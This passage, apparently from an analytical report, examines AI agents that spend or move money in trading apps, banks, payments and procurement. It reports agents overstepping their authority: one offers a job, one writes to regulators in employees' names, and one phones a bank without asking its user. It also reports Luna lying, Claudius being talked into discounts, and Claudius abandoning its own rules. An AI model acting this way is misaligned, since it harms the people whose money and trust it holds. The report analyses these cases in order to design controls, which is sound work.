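Pash learned of this from strangers who tagged him online. He suspected an attack, found none, and had to tell the agent what it had done. The agent joked publicly about the mistake. Pash could not reverse the transfer, but the publicity caused heavy trading in the token, and the agent earned a fee on every trade. By the end of the day the agent's wallet held more than $300,000, six times what Pash had put in. He owned the wallet, so there was no dispute over who should cover the loss.

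The size of the loss is uncertain. Pash puts it at about $450,000, while the agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars in a post quoted by ForkLog. Both figures multiply a number of tokens by a price, but selling a twentieth of a small currency's entire supply would push that price down. Pash estimates that the agent sent around 1,500 times the intended amount.

Pash had limited what he put into the wallet, but this did not cap the agent's spending because strangers could add to the wallet too. The agent came to hold several times more than he had decided to risk. A $500 cap on each transfer would have allowed the usual gift and blocked this one. As Pash noted, comparing the balance before and after the purchase would also have worked.

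### Sorting the cases by cause

Developers and investigators commonly attribute such failures to a misread instruction, a faulty record or tool, an action beyond the agent's permissions, or manipulation by someone else. Each cause requires a different fix. Several errors in these trials fit none of these causes, so the table adds a fifth, poor judgement.

| Cause | Example | What could have stopped it |
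|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Claudius treated a vote on a name for the chief executive agent as an election and declared an employee the winner | Keeping appointments outside the agent's powers |
| Faulty record or tool | Lobstar Wilde mistook its whole balance for its latest purchase | A limit on each transfer |
| Faulty record or tool | Claudius gave customers a payment account it had invented | Software that inserts the account from a fixed record |
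| Exceeded permission | Claudius offered an employee a job | A rule that only a person can send job offers |
| Exceeded permission | Mona wrote to regulators in employees' names | An email system that allows only the agent's own name |
| Outside manipulation | Customers talked Claudius into discounts and free goods | A checkout that refuses prices below cost |
| Poor judgement | Mona bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove | A person who knows the kitchen |

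Some cases belong in two rows. In the vote on a name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole department backed one choice, so manipulation came before the misreading. Anthropic's overseers had to take back control and restore the chief executive they had planned.

Published descriptions can also get the cause wrong. In the OECD's public list of AI incidents, the entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes Lobstar Wilde's loss to a misread request for a donation. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. In Pash's account, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its own balance. A developer who relied on the OECD's version might improve how the agent reads messages, and the agent could still empty the wallet after another crash.

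Poor judgement is the hardest cause to prevent with a rule. Software can block the sale of a cube for less than it cost, but it can block an order for eggs only if somebody has recorded that the kitchen has no stove and no other equipment that can cook them.

People noticed most of these errors before the agents did. A colleague knew the law on onions, the baristas were familiar with their oven, and strangers were watching a public wallet.

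### Errors that stay inside the company

Anthropic and Andon Labs published their agents' mistakes because they had set out to study them, and Lobstar Wilde's mistake was visible because it happened on a public blockchain in front of thousands of followers. Neither reason applies to a company that uses an agent to pay suppliers, buy parts or book freight.

If a company's agent pays a $7,200 invoice twice and the supplier returns the money, the finance department corrects the entry, and its records may never show whether the agent or a clerk made the mistake. If an agent books a lorry for the wrong day, the company pays a cancellation fee that looks like any other. Even the bearings factory's £72,000 order would be far too small to appear in a large manufacturer's accounts.

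A company that traces an error to its agent may not disclose it, because publishing the details could show criminals how to repeat it or embarrass the company in front of customers. A settlement with the software's supplier may also require confidentiality. Knight Capital and Citigroup had much less choice about disclosure, because their errors moved public markets and regulators investigated them.

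Lists of incidents cannot show how often agents fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of transactions, and a list supplies neither figure. Suppose a list records five wrong payments in a year when agents made a million payments. The failure rate was five in a million if every error became public, but one in a thousand if only one error in 200 did. The number of entries can also double without any change in the failure rate, because agents made twice as many payments or because journalists became more interested in agents.

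Incidents are difficult to count because one entry can cover several events. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) covers Luna's false statements, its surveillance of employees and its attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan in one entry, and Lobstar Wilde's single transfer also has one entry. Neither entry records how many purchases the agent made without trouble.

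Companies that use agents can measure their error rate because they know how many transactions the agents attempted. They need to record both completed and blocked attempts, since a blocked payment shows what the agent would have done without the control. If a company checks 10,000 of its agent's payments and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about three in 10,000, provided that errors are independent and the check would have caught them. The company has to restart the count when it changes the model or the kind of payment.

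## What agents are allowed to execute in commercial use

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave agents money to study how they would use it. In 2026, brokers, card issuers and cryptocurrency exchanges began selling similar arrangements to ordinary customers. Their announcements list what the agents can do. To judge how much they could lose, customers also need to know what an agent may do without their approval and which of their funds it can access.

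### Retail trading

Finder, a financial comparison site, read the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, which all introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026. The table combines Finder's comparison with launch reports and the companies' own documents.

| Product | Money the agent can trade with | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, with the customer's own agent | A dedicated account | Trade shares, options and cryptocurrency, if the customer has told it not to ask |
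| Robinhood Agents, built into the app | A dedicated account | No trades by default; trades within the customer's strategy and limits if she turns approvals off |
| Public Agents | The customer's Public accounts | Repeat trades and transfers that she confirmed in advance |
| SoFi, with Composer | Finder mentions no separate account | Trade by rules that she set in advance |
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate portfolio or the main balance | Trade cryptocurrency and derivatives within her limits |
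| Coinbase Advisor | The customer's Coinbase account | Nothing; she approves every action |
| Webull | The main brokerage account | Place orders; Finder lists no approval step |

These companies use the word "agent" for quite different software. eCommerceNews' *Public rolls out AI agents to automate trading strategies* (2026) reports that a Public customer describes a task in ordinary language and answers follow-up questions about timing and triggers before activating the agent. The software then carries out the transactions automatically and repeatedly under Public's terms. The launch text in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* promises that the agent will do only what the customer tells it. The product is therefore closer to a standing order set up by conversation. Public began the rollout with selected members in April.

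Such a product can still misread an instruction, but it does so before any money moves. Suppose a customer bought shares at $50, they rose to $80, and she now asks Public's software to sell if they fall 10%. The software will sell at $72 if it measures the fall from the peak, but at $45 if it measures from her purchase price. She can catch the mistake by reading the rule before she confirms it. Once she does confirm it, the software will apply the same rule every time.

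Robinhood allows much more discretion. On 27 May, it launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect an agent from another company, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to other software (Robinhood, 2026). One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is a fixed rule to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. Another tells the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the agent to decide which companies to include and how much of each to buy.

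An outside agent can place either kind of order without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. In June, outside agents on Robinhood could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought, according to the company's *Trading with your agent*. Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency but was still introducing its own approval step for trades by outside agents, according to Finder's guide to the product. Until a customer has that step, she relies on the agent to ask first. It may not do so reliably, since agents can break even their own rules, as Claudius did when it soon abandoned its ban on discounts.

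### Announced, launched and used

Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler version, Robinhood Agents, on 29 September. The agents are part of the app, so a customer can create one without connecting outside software. By default, she must approve each trade manually, but she can turn this setting off at any time. Doing so moves her from approver to observer on the autonomy scale described earlier.

Robinhood announced that its trading agents were "coming soon" to eligible American customers, but Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described them the same day as already released. By the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* invited customers to get started in the app, but still listed Loops, which would let an agent act on a standing instruction around the clock, as a future feature. The "millions" in Roberts's title are customers who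 could use the agents, and nobody has reported how many do.

For the earlier product, Robinhood reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but most of them could be harmless, because the tools include looking up prices, positions and past orders as well as placing and cancelling trades. An agent that checked one price every two minutes during New York trading hours would use a tool 195 times a day without buying anything. An opened account may also contain $20 or nothing. To show how much authority customers have handed over, Robinhood would have to publish the number and value of trades that agents placed without approval.

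### Which money the agent can reach

Robinhood requires a dedicated account for agents, which limits the money they can trade with. Webull's service connects to the customer's main account, and Finder found no mention of a separate one in the company's disclosures. If a customer with $60,000 at a broker puts $2,000 of it into a dedicated account, and her agent spends all $2,000 on a stock that falls 40%, she loses $800. If the agent could trade with her whole balance and made the same mistake, she would lose $24,000.

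A Robinhood agent can spend only the money in a dedicated account, but it can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, holdings and order history. A customer who gives an agent $50 to experiment with therefore also gives it, and the company that runs it, a detailed record of her investments.

Losses may exceed the balance of the agent's dedicated account. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the balance reliably limits losses only if the agent sticks to trades that cannot lose more than the account holds.

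Coinbase for Agents, which launched on 11 June, lets customers choose whether their agent trades from an isolated portfolio or from their main balance (SiliconANGLE, 2026). BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Opens Crypto Trading to AI Agents Through New Tool* quotes the company comparing the arrangement to a gift card. The comparison suits an isolated portfolio with $200 in it, but connecting a main balance is much closer to giving the agent a bank account, which Coinbase contrasts with the gift card.

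Reports of the launch disagree about whether customers could set spending limits at first. SiliconANGLE says customers set them before the agent starts, while BeInCrypto lists spending caps and maximum trade sizes among the controls still to come. Finder's later comparison treats both capital limits and trade-size caps as available. Most likely, the size of the isolated portfolio was the main limit at first and Coinbase added the others later.

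Agents could trade cryptocurrency and derivatives from the start, and Coinbase said it planned to add shares, index funds, prediction markets and commodities. Derivatives allow leverage, as in the Alpha Arena contest, so an agent can lose a small portfolio faster than by buying coins outright.

Coinbase's other product, Coinbase Advisor, recommends trades and can carry them out, but only after the customer approves each one. Coinbase has registered it with the SEC as an investment adviser. Coinbase lets customers waive this approval for agents built by somebody else.

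### Banks and trading firms

Banks have been slower than retail brokers to let new AI systems make decisions about money. In its June 2026 consultation report, the FSB found that banks are quickly adopting AI for fraud detection, document processing and internal controls, but remain more cautious about core financial decisions in the front office, which trades and deals with clients. They worry about risk and about being unable to explain what the software did. The findings draw on surveys and on discussions between authorities and the industry.

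The FSB also lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI, so machines at large firms do trade without human approval. But it describes the early adopters as users of traditional machine learning, which estimates quantities such as volatility from past data. High-frequency trading requires reactions within a fraction of a second, which is far too fast for a language model that reads the news and writes out a plan. A retail investor with a $500 account may let a language model choose and place trades with fewer internal approvals than a bank would require, because the bank has much more to lose and answers to supervisors for its controls.

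Some agents inside banks examine transactions instead of starting them. In June 2025, BNY was using one agent to validate payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Another looked for security weaknesses in the bank's software, wrote code to fix them and asked a manager to approve it. Some of these "digital employees" had company logins, but BNY restricted the information they could access. JPMorgan Chase was deciding case by case how much access to give its agents.

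An agent that only validates payments can still cause harm. If it wrongly rejects a payroll file on a Friday afternoon, staff may not receive their wages until Monday. The agent cannot choose a new payee, though, and the bank can release the payment once somebody notices the error.

### Payments and online purchases

Robinhood launched a credit card for agents together with its trading service in May. A customer can, for example, ask her agent to find and buy the cheapest flight. She sets a monthly limit and chooses whether the agent must ask before every purchase or only above a certain amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks*. She can also delete the virtual card at any time. Robinhood planned to extend the feature to its $695-a-year Platinum Card later in 2026.

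An approval threshold stops an agent from booking an expensive flight without permission, and a monthly limit caps total spending on purchases below that threshold. Neither control stops the agent from booking a cheap flight that leaves from the wrong airport.

The card networks have built similar services for other banks' customers. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that replace the card number with a digital token for the agent to use. Unlike a card number, a token can carry restrictions, such as use only at a particular merchant or up to a maximum amount.

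Coinbase for Agents supported trading at launch, with payments to follow. The Defiant's *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay* reported that agents would be able to use x402 the following week. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for data or other online services as it requests them, usually with stablecoins. An agent researching a trade could, for example, buy a paywalled report for 50 cents without opening an account with the publisher.

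The only published count of such payments is second-hand. LeoDex's *Coinbase Launches AI Agent Tool for Autonomous Crypto Trading* reports that the cryptocurrency firm Keyrock counted 176 million transactions by AI agents between May 2025 and April 2026, worth $73 million in total. That averages about 41 cents per transaction. The total is roughly a twentieth of what Citigroup sold from its mistaken basket in 14 minutes.

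Payments that small are well suited to automation because nobody would approve half a million of them a day by hand, and a single wrong one hardly matters. The danger is repeated errors. An agent stuck in a loop, buying the same 41-cent report every second, would spend about $35,000 in a day.

It is also hard to confirm that software described as an agent chose to make these payments. A script that pays a fixed fee for each weather report would look the same on a blockchain as an agent that decided the report was worth buying. LeoDex describes research by Pantera Capital, Stanford University and others on cryptocurrency projects that market themselves as agents. Many of the projects gave no clear evidence that they executed trades autonomously, and a substantial share were basic connections to other software.

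A shop can refuse to deal with an agent even if the customer has given it permission to buy. Blaze Media (2026) reports that Amazon and Kohl's have blocked outside agents, and that United Airlines has stopped unauthorised ones from booking flights. Amazon directs shoppers to its own Alexa assistant instead. A shop may have good security reasons for blocking agents, but it also has a commercial reason to keep out software that compares its prices with its rivals' prices.

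### Agents in bank customers' accounts

In late October 2026, Axios reported that major American banks had found outside AI agents working in customers' online accounts. The agents did not come through products the banks had approved. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, as Axios reporter Madison Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. This breaks most banks' rules, which require a human to log in.

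The word "unauthorised" has two meanings in the coverage. A customer who shares her password has authorised the agent, although her bank has not. Mills said that the agents were largely following their users' instructions. But Axios also found apparent cases of agents acting without customers' approval. In one, an agent phoned a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, made the same distinction and objected to treating the activity as a cyberattack. He suggested that banks could give agents read-only access, which would let them comment on a customer's restaurant spending but not move her money.

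How easily a bank can limit an agent depends on how the customer connects it. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that Meta's assistant Muse can reach accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. If the customer grants access through her bank's own portal, the bank knows that software is connecting and can restrict it to reading. If she shares her password, the agent can try anything she could do herself. The bank sees a correct login and has to guess from behaviour whether a person or an agent is using the account.

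Banks struggle to tell whether an agent is acting with the customer's consent. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, several have plans to quickly secure or restore accounts after a serious incident.

Read-only access would not have prevented the complaint by phone. An agent that can see a disputed charge and make calls can ask bank staff to act on it. If it has the answers to the security questions, it might persuade staff to move money. A bank that wants to limit an agent to reading has to enforce that limit in its call centre as well as on its website.

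The evidence for the Axios report is mixed. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that the claim that agents exceeded their instructions rests on unnamed sources at several banks. Morgan Stanley told CBS News it had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. None of these reports gives the number of affected accounts or the total loss. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* describes transactions that banks' systems blocked even though the customers had shared their login details.

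The only indication of scale comes from Richard Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, who said that he receives a daily report of how often the company has blocked an agent, and that "it's not many". He thought few people were using agents for their finances. The report can only include agents that Schwab recognised, so it may omit an agent that uses a customer's password and clicks at a human pace.

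JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not admit every outside agent because of the risk to clients and the bank. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting automated access, and many banks allow only certain AI tools to read accounts, according to a Financial Times report cited by Mother Jones. Some have also changed their terms to make customers pay for an agent's mistakes.

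A blanket ban could push customers towards the riskier method, because someone who finds her agent useful may give it her password if her bank offers it no official connection. American Express instead lets cardholders connect their accounts to Muse, with permissions they can limit or withdraw, according to a post by Sacks that Blaze Media quotes.

### Purchasing and freight

Companies that buy goods or arrange transport usually give an agent authority over one step of the process. Walmart, for example, has used software from Pactum to negotiate with some of its suppliers since a pilot that began in 2021. The software bargains by chat over terms such as discounts and payment dates, within ranges that Walmart's buyers set beforehand. Human buyers may not have time to negotiate with thousands of small suppliers, so for many of them the realistic alternative is no negotiation.

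Negotiating software can commit a company to contract terms without placing an order or sending a payment. If a supplier that sells a buyer $1.2 million of goods a year agrees to wait 45 days for payment instead of 30, the buyer keeps about $49,000 more cash on hand, and the supplier has to cover that amount from other sources. If the software mistakenly agreed to pay 15 days sooner instead, the buyer would lose the use of the same amount until someone renegotiated the contract.

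Many purchasing systems already issue orders automatically when a request matches an approved supplier, catalogue price and budget. Adding a language model that writes the request or chooses the supplier may not change who approves the order, but it does if the company lets the model's choice go straight to the automatic step. Buyers of such a system should therefore ask whether a person or another program handles the order after the agent picks a supplier, because a product demonstration may look the same either way.

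In freight, C.H. Robinson, a large American broker that matches companies' shipments with lorries, uses AI agents to answer price requests, accept loads and schedule collections and deliveries. A wrong delivery appointment may need only a phone call to fix if someone notices in time, or may lead to a waiting fee if the lorry arrives at a closed warehouse. A wrong price quote can be much more expensive, even though the agent is only answering a customer's question. Suppose a broker's agent quotes $1,800 for a journey and the customer accepts, but the cheapest available lorry costs $2,100. The broker loses $300 if it honours the price. If out-of-date rates lead the agent to make the same error on 200 loads, the broker loses $60,000 by honouring them all.

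A figure for "tasks completed by agents" in freight or purchasing can combine quotes, appointments and binding bookings. Such figures would be clearer if companies counted each type separately and stated how many the agents sent without a person reading them first.

### What surveys measure

Surveys often count the firms that use agents, as Mills's review does, but this shows little about what the agents are allowed to execute. A bank counts as a user whether its agent summarises complaints or pays compensation for them. PYMNTS's June 2025 article on banks' agents covers companies that were still considering agents and had not yet decided what the agents could do. Two-thirds of finance chiefs at large companies that had already automated heavily with generative AI were considering agents, compared with 11% at companies that still relied on manual work.

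Consumers are much less willing to use an agent that also pays. Half of Americans say they have made a retail purchase with the help of AI, but only 24% are willing to let an agent shop and pay, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The article doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions. In a random sample of 1,000, the 24% would have a margin of error of less than three percentage points, so the wording is probably the larger source of uncertainty. If the question didn't specify a purchase, respondents could have imagined anything from a bag of dog food to a sofa. Many who would refuse might accept an agent limited to $40 a month at one supermarket.

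Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for agent purchases in September that cover several of the same fears. PYMNTS reports that customers worry an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and that they don't know whom to contact if something goes wrong. The banks also warn that some providers could steer agents towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks have a commercial interest in this argument, because their own cards and accounts would compete with those methods, but refund rights do differ widely, as described earlier.

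Surveys can also be a poor guide to how much authority people give agents. Someone who says she would never let software spend her money may later leave approvals off because frequent notifications annoy her, while someone who calls herself enthusiastic may keep every approval on. Brokers and card companies can observe these choices directly. The share of customers who turn approvals off, and how soon they do so, would be a better measure of delegated authority than the number of accounts or survey answers.

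## Why these systems are described as efficiency tools

Companies that sell payment and purchasing agents to businesses mostly describe them by the work they save. An agent that pays suppliers does save work, but it also has authority over the buyer's money. A buyer who hears only about the saved work may never ask how much money the agent could lose.

### The same capability in different words

Visa's *From checkout to continuous flow* describes agents that forecast a manufacturer's need for raw materials, renegotiate supplier contracts when the market shifts, and pay by card, instant transfer or another suitable method. Visa says this makes work flow more smoothly, frees finance staff for strategic tasks and gives them a clearer view of the company's cash. It says the financial improvements could be measurable but gives no figure, and it does not mention spending limits or possible losses.

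Visa lists safeguards, including authentication, fraud monitoring, audit trails and dispute resolution. These would help against a thief who changes a supplier's account number, but would do little about an agent that renegotiates a contract on poor terms, because every payment under that contract would be authorised and sent to the right account.

Public bodies use similar language, but they also describe the risks. In its June consultation report, the FSB lists "reduced manual intervention" as a possible benefit of agents that scan the news and prepare trades. The FSB later lists actions taken without human approval among the risks, and warns that as agents become more widely used, people can't realistically monitor their decisions in real time.

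Mills describes the benefits and risks of AI for each human role. For an operator, AI improves efficiency and understanding but may be inaccurate. For an observer, it provides continuous service, but consent, accountability and redress become harder to secure.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. About 80% of those whose organisations use AI said they were pursuing efficiency with it.

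| Source | Gain | Authority the AI has | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Staff time, better contract terms, clearer view of cash | Renegotiates contracts, chooses how to pay, pays | No amount given |
| FSB case studies | Hours or days saved, less fraud | Mostly drafts and proposals that staff review | Risks described separately, without amounts |
| Mills | Productivity, lower costs, continuous service | Depends on the human's role | Type of harm named for each role |

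Faster payment gets the supplier its money sooner but gives the buyer less time to cancel a mistake, so the supplier may describe it as a benefit and the buyer as a risk.

### The savings that firms have measured

There is a strong case for calling agents efficiency tools, because they save both labour and waiting time on every transaction. One insurer in the FSB's case studies receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary quote. Staff used to take one to three days to answer, but AI now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds and an underwriter reviews it.

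The FSB gives the turnaround time but not the hours worked. If an assessment took 30 minutes by hand and checking a draft takes 10, the insurer saves about 1,300 hours a month, the work of eight or nine people. A regional bank in the case studies cut the time to prepare a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes.

In accounts departments, delay can cost more than labour. Suppliers often offer a discount for early payment, such as 2% for paying within ten days. If a company receives $20 million of such invoices a year and misses half of the discounts because bills sit in inboxes, it loses $200,000. An agent that got the bills paid on time could save that money without replacing any staff.

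Agents can also prevent losses. A large bank in the case studies uses an agent to spot new fraud patterns and propose rules for blocking them. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year. The FSB says only that the agent helped, and the size of its effect can't be determined without a comparable bank that didn't use one.

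In all these examples, a person still checks the result. Underwriters review the quotes, credit approvers use the proposals as reference material, and fraud analysts approve each new rule. The best-documented savings therefore come from preparing decisions, which carries much less risk than executing them. The insurer eliminated days of waiting, and letting the software send quotes unchecked would save only the remaining minutes of review, so justifying execution would require separate figures. The FSB chose these cases to illustrate good practice, so they are a poor guide to how often such projects fail.

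### More agents, little change in profit

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among all respondents, 37% said AI had added to operating profit, about the same as the 39% that IT Brief Australia reported for the 2025 edition.

These figures are weaker evidence against agents than they first appear. Respondents from large organisations made up a little over a third of the 2026 sample, so a 13-point rise among them affects about 5% of everyone surveyed. If half of that 5% had begun to profit from AI, the overall share would have risen by only two or three points. Chance could hide a change that small, even in a random sample. The question also covered all uses of AI, and companies most often scale up agents in IT, knowledge management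 and software engineering, where agents seldom buy or pay for anything.

The survey's results, however, cast doubt on whether saved hours turn into money. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But an accountant who saves five hours a week is still paid the same, so her employer gains only if it needs fewer people, avoids hiring or puts the hours to profitable use. Only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped reduce the workforce over the past year, although 32% had expected that in the previous survey.

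Survey respondents reported lower costs in individual departments, most often in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. These are their own estimates, and the survey included no question about whether the AI executed transactions or only prepared them.

### Where the description comes from

Many agents come from companies that already sold software for invoices, purchasing or payments, and these companies have little reason to change their sales pitch when they add an agent. Visa begins its account of business agents with the decades of work that went into making checkouts faster. Mills similarly places AI in a line of earlier technologies that automated parts of financial services.

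Products with a different history and different customers are advertised differently. Robinhood promotes its trading agents to private investors under the slogan "Put institutional power to work", and Coinbase compares its product to a gift card. Private investors have no payroll to cut, so they care less about saving hours than about what the agent can do with their money.

A finance director who wants to buy an agent also needs a number for the budget request. She can estimate savings before the purchase by multiplying hours saved by wages, but she has no comparable figure for a loss that has never happened. The FSB lists time savings, sometimes converted into money, among the measures that boards may receive. It also lists failures and risk reports, so a board that follows its advice would see both the savings and the risks.

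An agent that occasionally causes large losses can look safe even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose an agent saves $1 million a year and has a 5% annual chance of causing a $3 million loss. Its expected loss is $150,000 a year, far less than it saves, and 86% of companies that use it will go three years without such a loss. If the chance were 40%, the expected loss would be $1.2 million a year, more than the agent saves. Yet 60% of its users would still have a successful first year to report, and their reports would look the same as those from companies with the safer agent.

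Sellers also benefit from this description. A payment network earns fees when businesses pay through it, and an advertisement that opened with possible losses would probably win fewer customers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the FSB and Mills use much of the same language and have nothing to sell. Both may partly repeat how firms describe themselves, though, because the FSB drew on input from financial institutions and their technology suppliers, and Mills drew on 140 written submissions and many meetings.

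The simplest explanation is that the description is usually accurate. On an ordinary day, an agent that pays invoices correctly is an efficiency tool.

All of these explanations can be true at once, and published documents cannot show which one mattered most to a particular seller. Visa's page doesn't mention possible losses, but neither do most advertisements, and Visa's contracts may cover them in detail. Showing that a company chose the word "efficiency" to avoid scrutiny would require internal evidence, such as a sales manual telling staff to keep a customer's risk committee out of the discussion. Neither Visa's page nor the two public reports contain such evidence.

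### What the label changes

If a company buys an agent as productivity software, its IT and accounts departments may be the only ones to examine it, and they are likely to ask about price, data security and whether it works with existing systems. Treating the purchase as a grant of payment authority gives the company's treasurer and internal auditors reason to ask which accounts the agent can draw on, how much it can spend in a day and who can stop it.

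The FSB recommends assessing each use of AI by its importance and risk. Who reviews it would then not depend on whether it is labelled an efficiency tool. The FSB also suggests that boards list the uses they prohibit, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business.

Calling a system an efficiency tool can also affect which tests a company considers sufficient. The regional bank's credit tool extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of its text as valuable reference material. Those results are useful for a draft that an expert will check, but an agent that paid 2,000 invoices a day and misread the amount on one in five would send 400 wrong payments a day. An agent that executes payments also needs tests that a drafting tool does not, such as whether it pays twice after a lost connection and whether the kill switch works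 halfway through a batch.

Cost per invoice, a common measure in accounts departments, usually covers staff and software but not money spent by mistake. If an agent cuts the cost from $8 to $3 on 10,000 invoices a month, the department reports a monthly saving of $50,000. The bearings factory's mistaken £72,000 order would not affect this measure, because the order would pass the three-way match and the department would count the payment as a success. To detect the mistake, the factory would need another measure, such as how often it returns, resells or never uses what its agent bought.

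### Whether EU law treats these agents as high-risk

The EU AI Act divides AI systems into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. Most systems are minimal-risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, while high-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. The Act's *Annex III*, which lists high-risk uses, includes two from private finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not name trading, payments or procurement.

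According to the EU AI Act's introductory text, those two uses are on the list because they can lead to discrimination or harm people's livelihoods. The amount of money involved doesn't decide whether a system is high-risk, so software that assesses whether a person can repay a €500 loan normally is, while an agent isn't high-risk just because it pays suppliers €50 million.

Some cases are closer to the line, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) address several of them:

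- **Payments:** payment services count as essential, but this matters only when AI assesses a person's creditworthiness for them. A bank's system that assesses a customer before granting an overdraft is covered, but the agent that spends the overdraft is not.
- **Trading:** buying shares and borrowing money to trade do not count as essential services, so a credit check used only for those purposes is not covered either.
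- **Procurement:** software that compares tenders is not covered merely because a self-employed person might submit one. It is covered if it in effect evaluates or selects the person instead of the offer.

An agent that picks the cheapest quote for repairing a factory roof would therefore normally fall outside the list, while one that ranks individual roofers by their work history would probably fall within it. A company can't necessarily avoid the classification by splitting the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

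The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for systems on the list apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Other duties already apply to systems outside the list. For example, a supplier's clerk who bargains with an agent by chat generally has to be told that it is AI.

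A seller can therefore often say truthfully that its payment agent is not high-risk under the Act. That classification doesn't mean the agent is unlikely to lose much money, and it doesn't exempt the agent from other law, such as the EU's rules on algorithmic trading.

### The cost of asking first

Each time an agent stops to ask for confirmation, it uses up some of the staff time it was meant to save. The invented company makes 2,000 supplier payments a day. If a clerk who costs $40 an hour needs six minutes to process each invoice by hand, full automation saves $8,000 a day before the cost of the software. If the clerk spends two minutes checking each payment the agent makes, the checks cost about $2,700 a day, a third of that saving.

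Under the earlier assumptions about errors, reviewers and recovery, those checks also prevent $9,600 of losses a day. If the company stopped checking, it would save $2,700 a day in wages but be about $6,900 a day worse off overall.

However, the company does not have to check every payment. With those assumptions, a check prevents an average loss of 0.12% of the payment's value, so a $1.33 check pays for itself on payments above about $1,100. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the threshold would rise to about $11,000. A more accurate agent therefore justifies fewer checks, provided the company has measured the agent's accuracy on that kind of payment.

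The company can keep most of the saving if a few payments account for most of the money. Suppose the largest 200 payments each day make up 70% of the total value. Checking only those costs about $270 and prevents roughly $6,700 of losses. Checking the other 1,800 costs $2,400 and prevents about $2,900 of losses, a net gain of only about $500. These averages assume that errors are equally likely on large and small payments, and they leave out faults that affect many payments at once, such as a corrupted supplier file.

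The company also has to choose which steps a person must confirm. The FSB notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. If a buyer spent 20 seconds approving each of 300 searches, comparisons and messages, one purchase would take 100 minutes of her time. If she approved only the purchase order, she might spend two minutes and could still stop the agent before it committed the company to the purchase.

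Having a person check a 41-cent payment for online data would cost more than three times the payment. For urgent payments, the delay costs more than the approver's wages. For example, if a $10,000 invoice carries a 2% discount for payment within ten days and the approver is away until day 12, the company loses $200, which is 150 times the cost of having the payment checked.

Confirmations look more expensive in a budget than they are, because the accounts show reviewers' wages but not the losses they prevent. A manager who promised to save $2 million a year with full automation would report only $1.3 million if staff checked every payment. The manager could close the gap by raising the amount above which payments need approval, and the next report would probably show only the savings. The company can make the comparison fairer by recording every wrong payment that reviewers stop and estimating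 how much of that money it would not have recovered.

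## Technical limits on what an agent can execute

If a company can't afford to have a person check every payment, software can do it at almost no cost. Davidovic and Tourpe propose a three-layer design for this. In the intent layer, the agent works out what to buy or pay and writes a structured request. In the authorisation layer, software applies fixed rules to check the request against the agent's mandate and legal requirements such as sanctions lists. In the settlement layer, the payment system carries out what the rules allow, without changing or reinterpreting it.

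The bearings factory's agent might submit a request to pay £7,200 to supplier 114 for a particular invoice. The authorisation software looks up the supplier and compares the amount with the limit. If the request fails either check, the software rejects it or returns it to the agent to revise.

Davidovic and Tourpe propose the layers as a design principle and don't claim that all payment systems already work this way. People still choose the rules, and software enforces a bad limit as consistently as a good one. An agent can also try again after a failed request is returned to it, so the rules have to count what it has already spent in case it splits a large payment into smaller ones to stay under the limit.

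### Limits inside and outside the model

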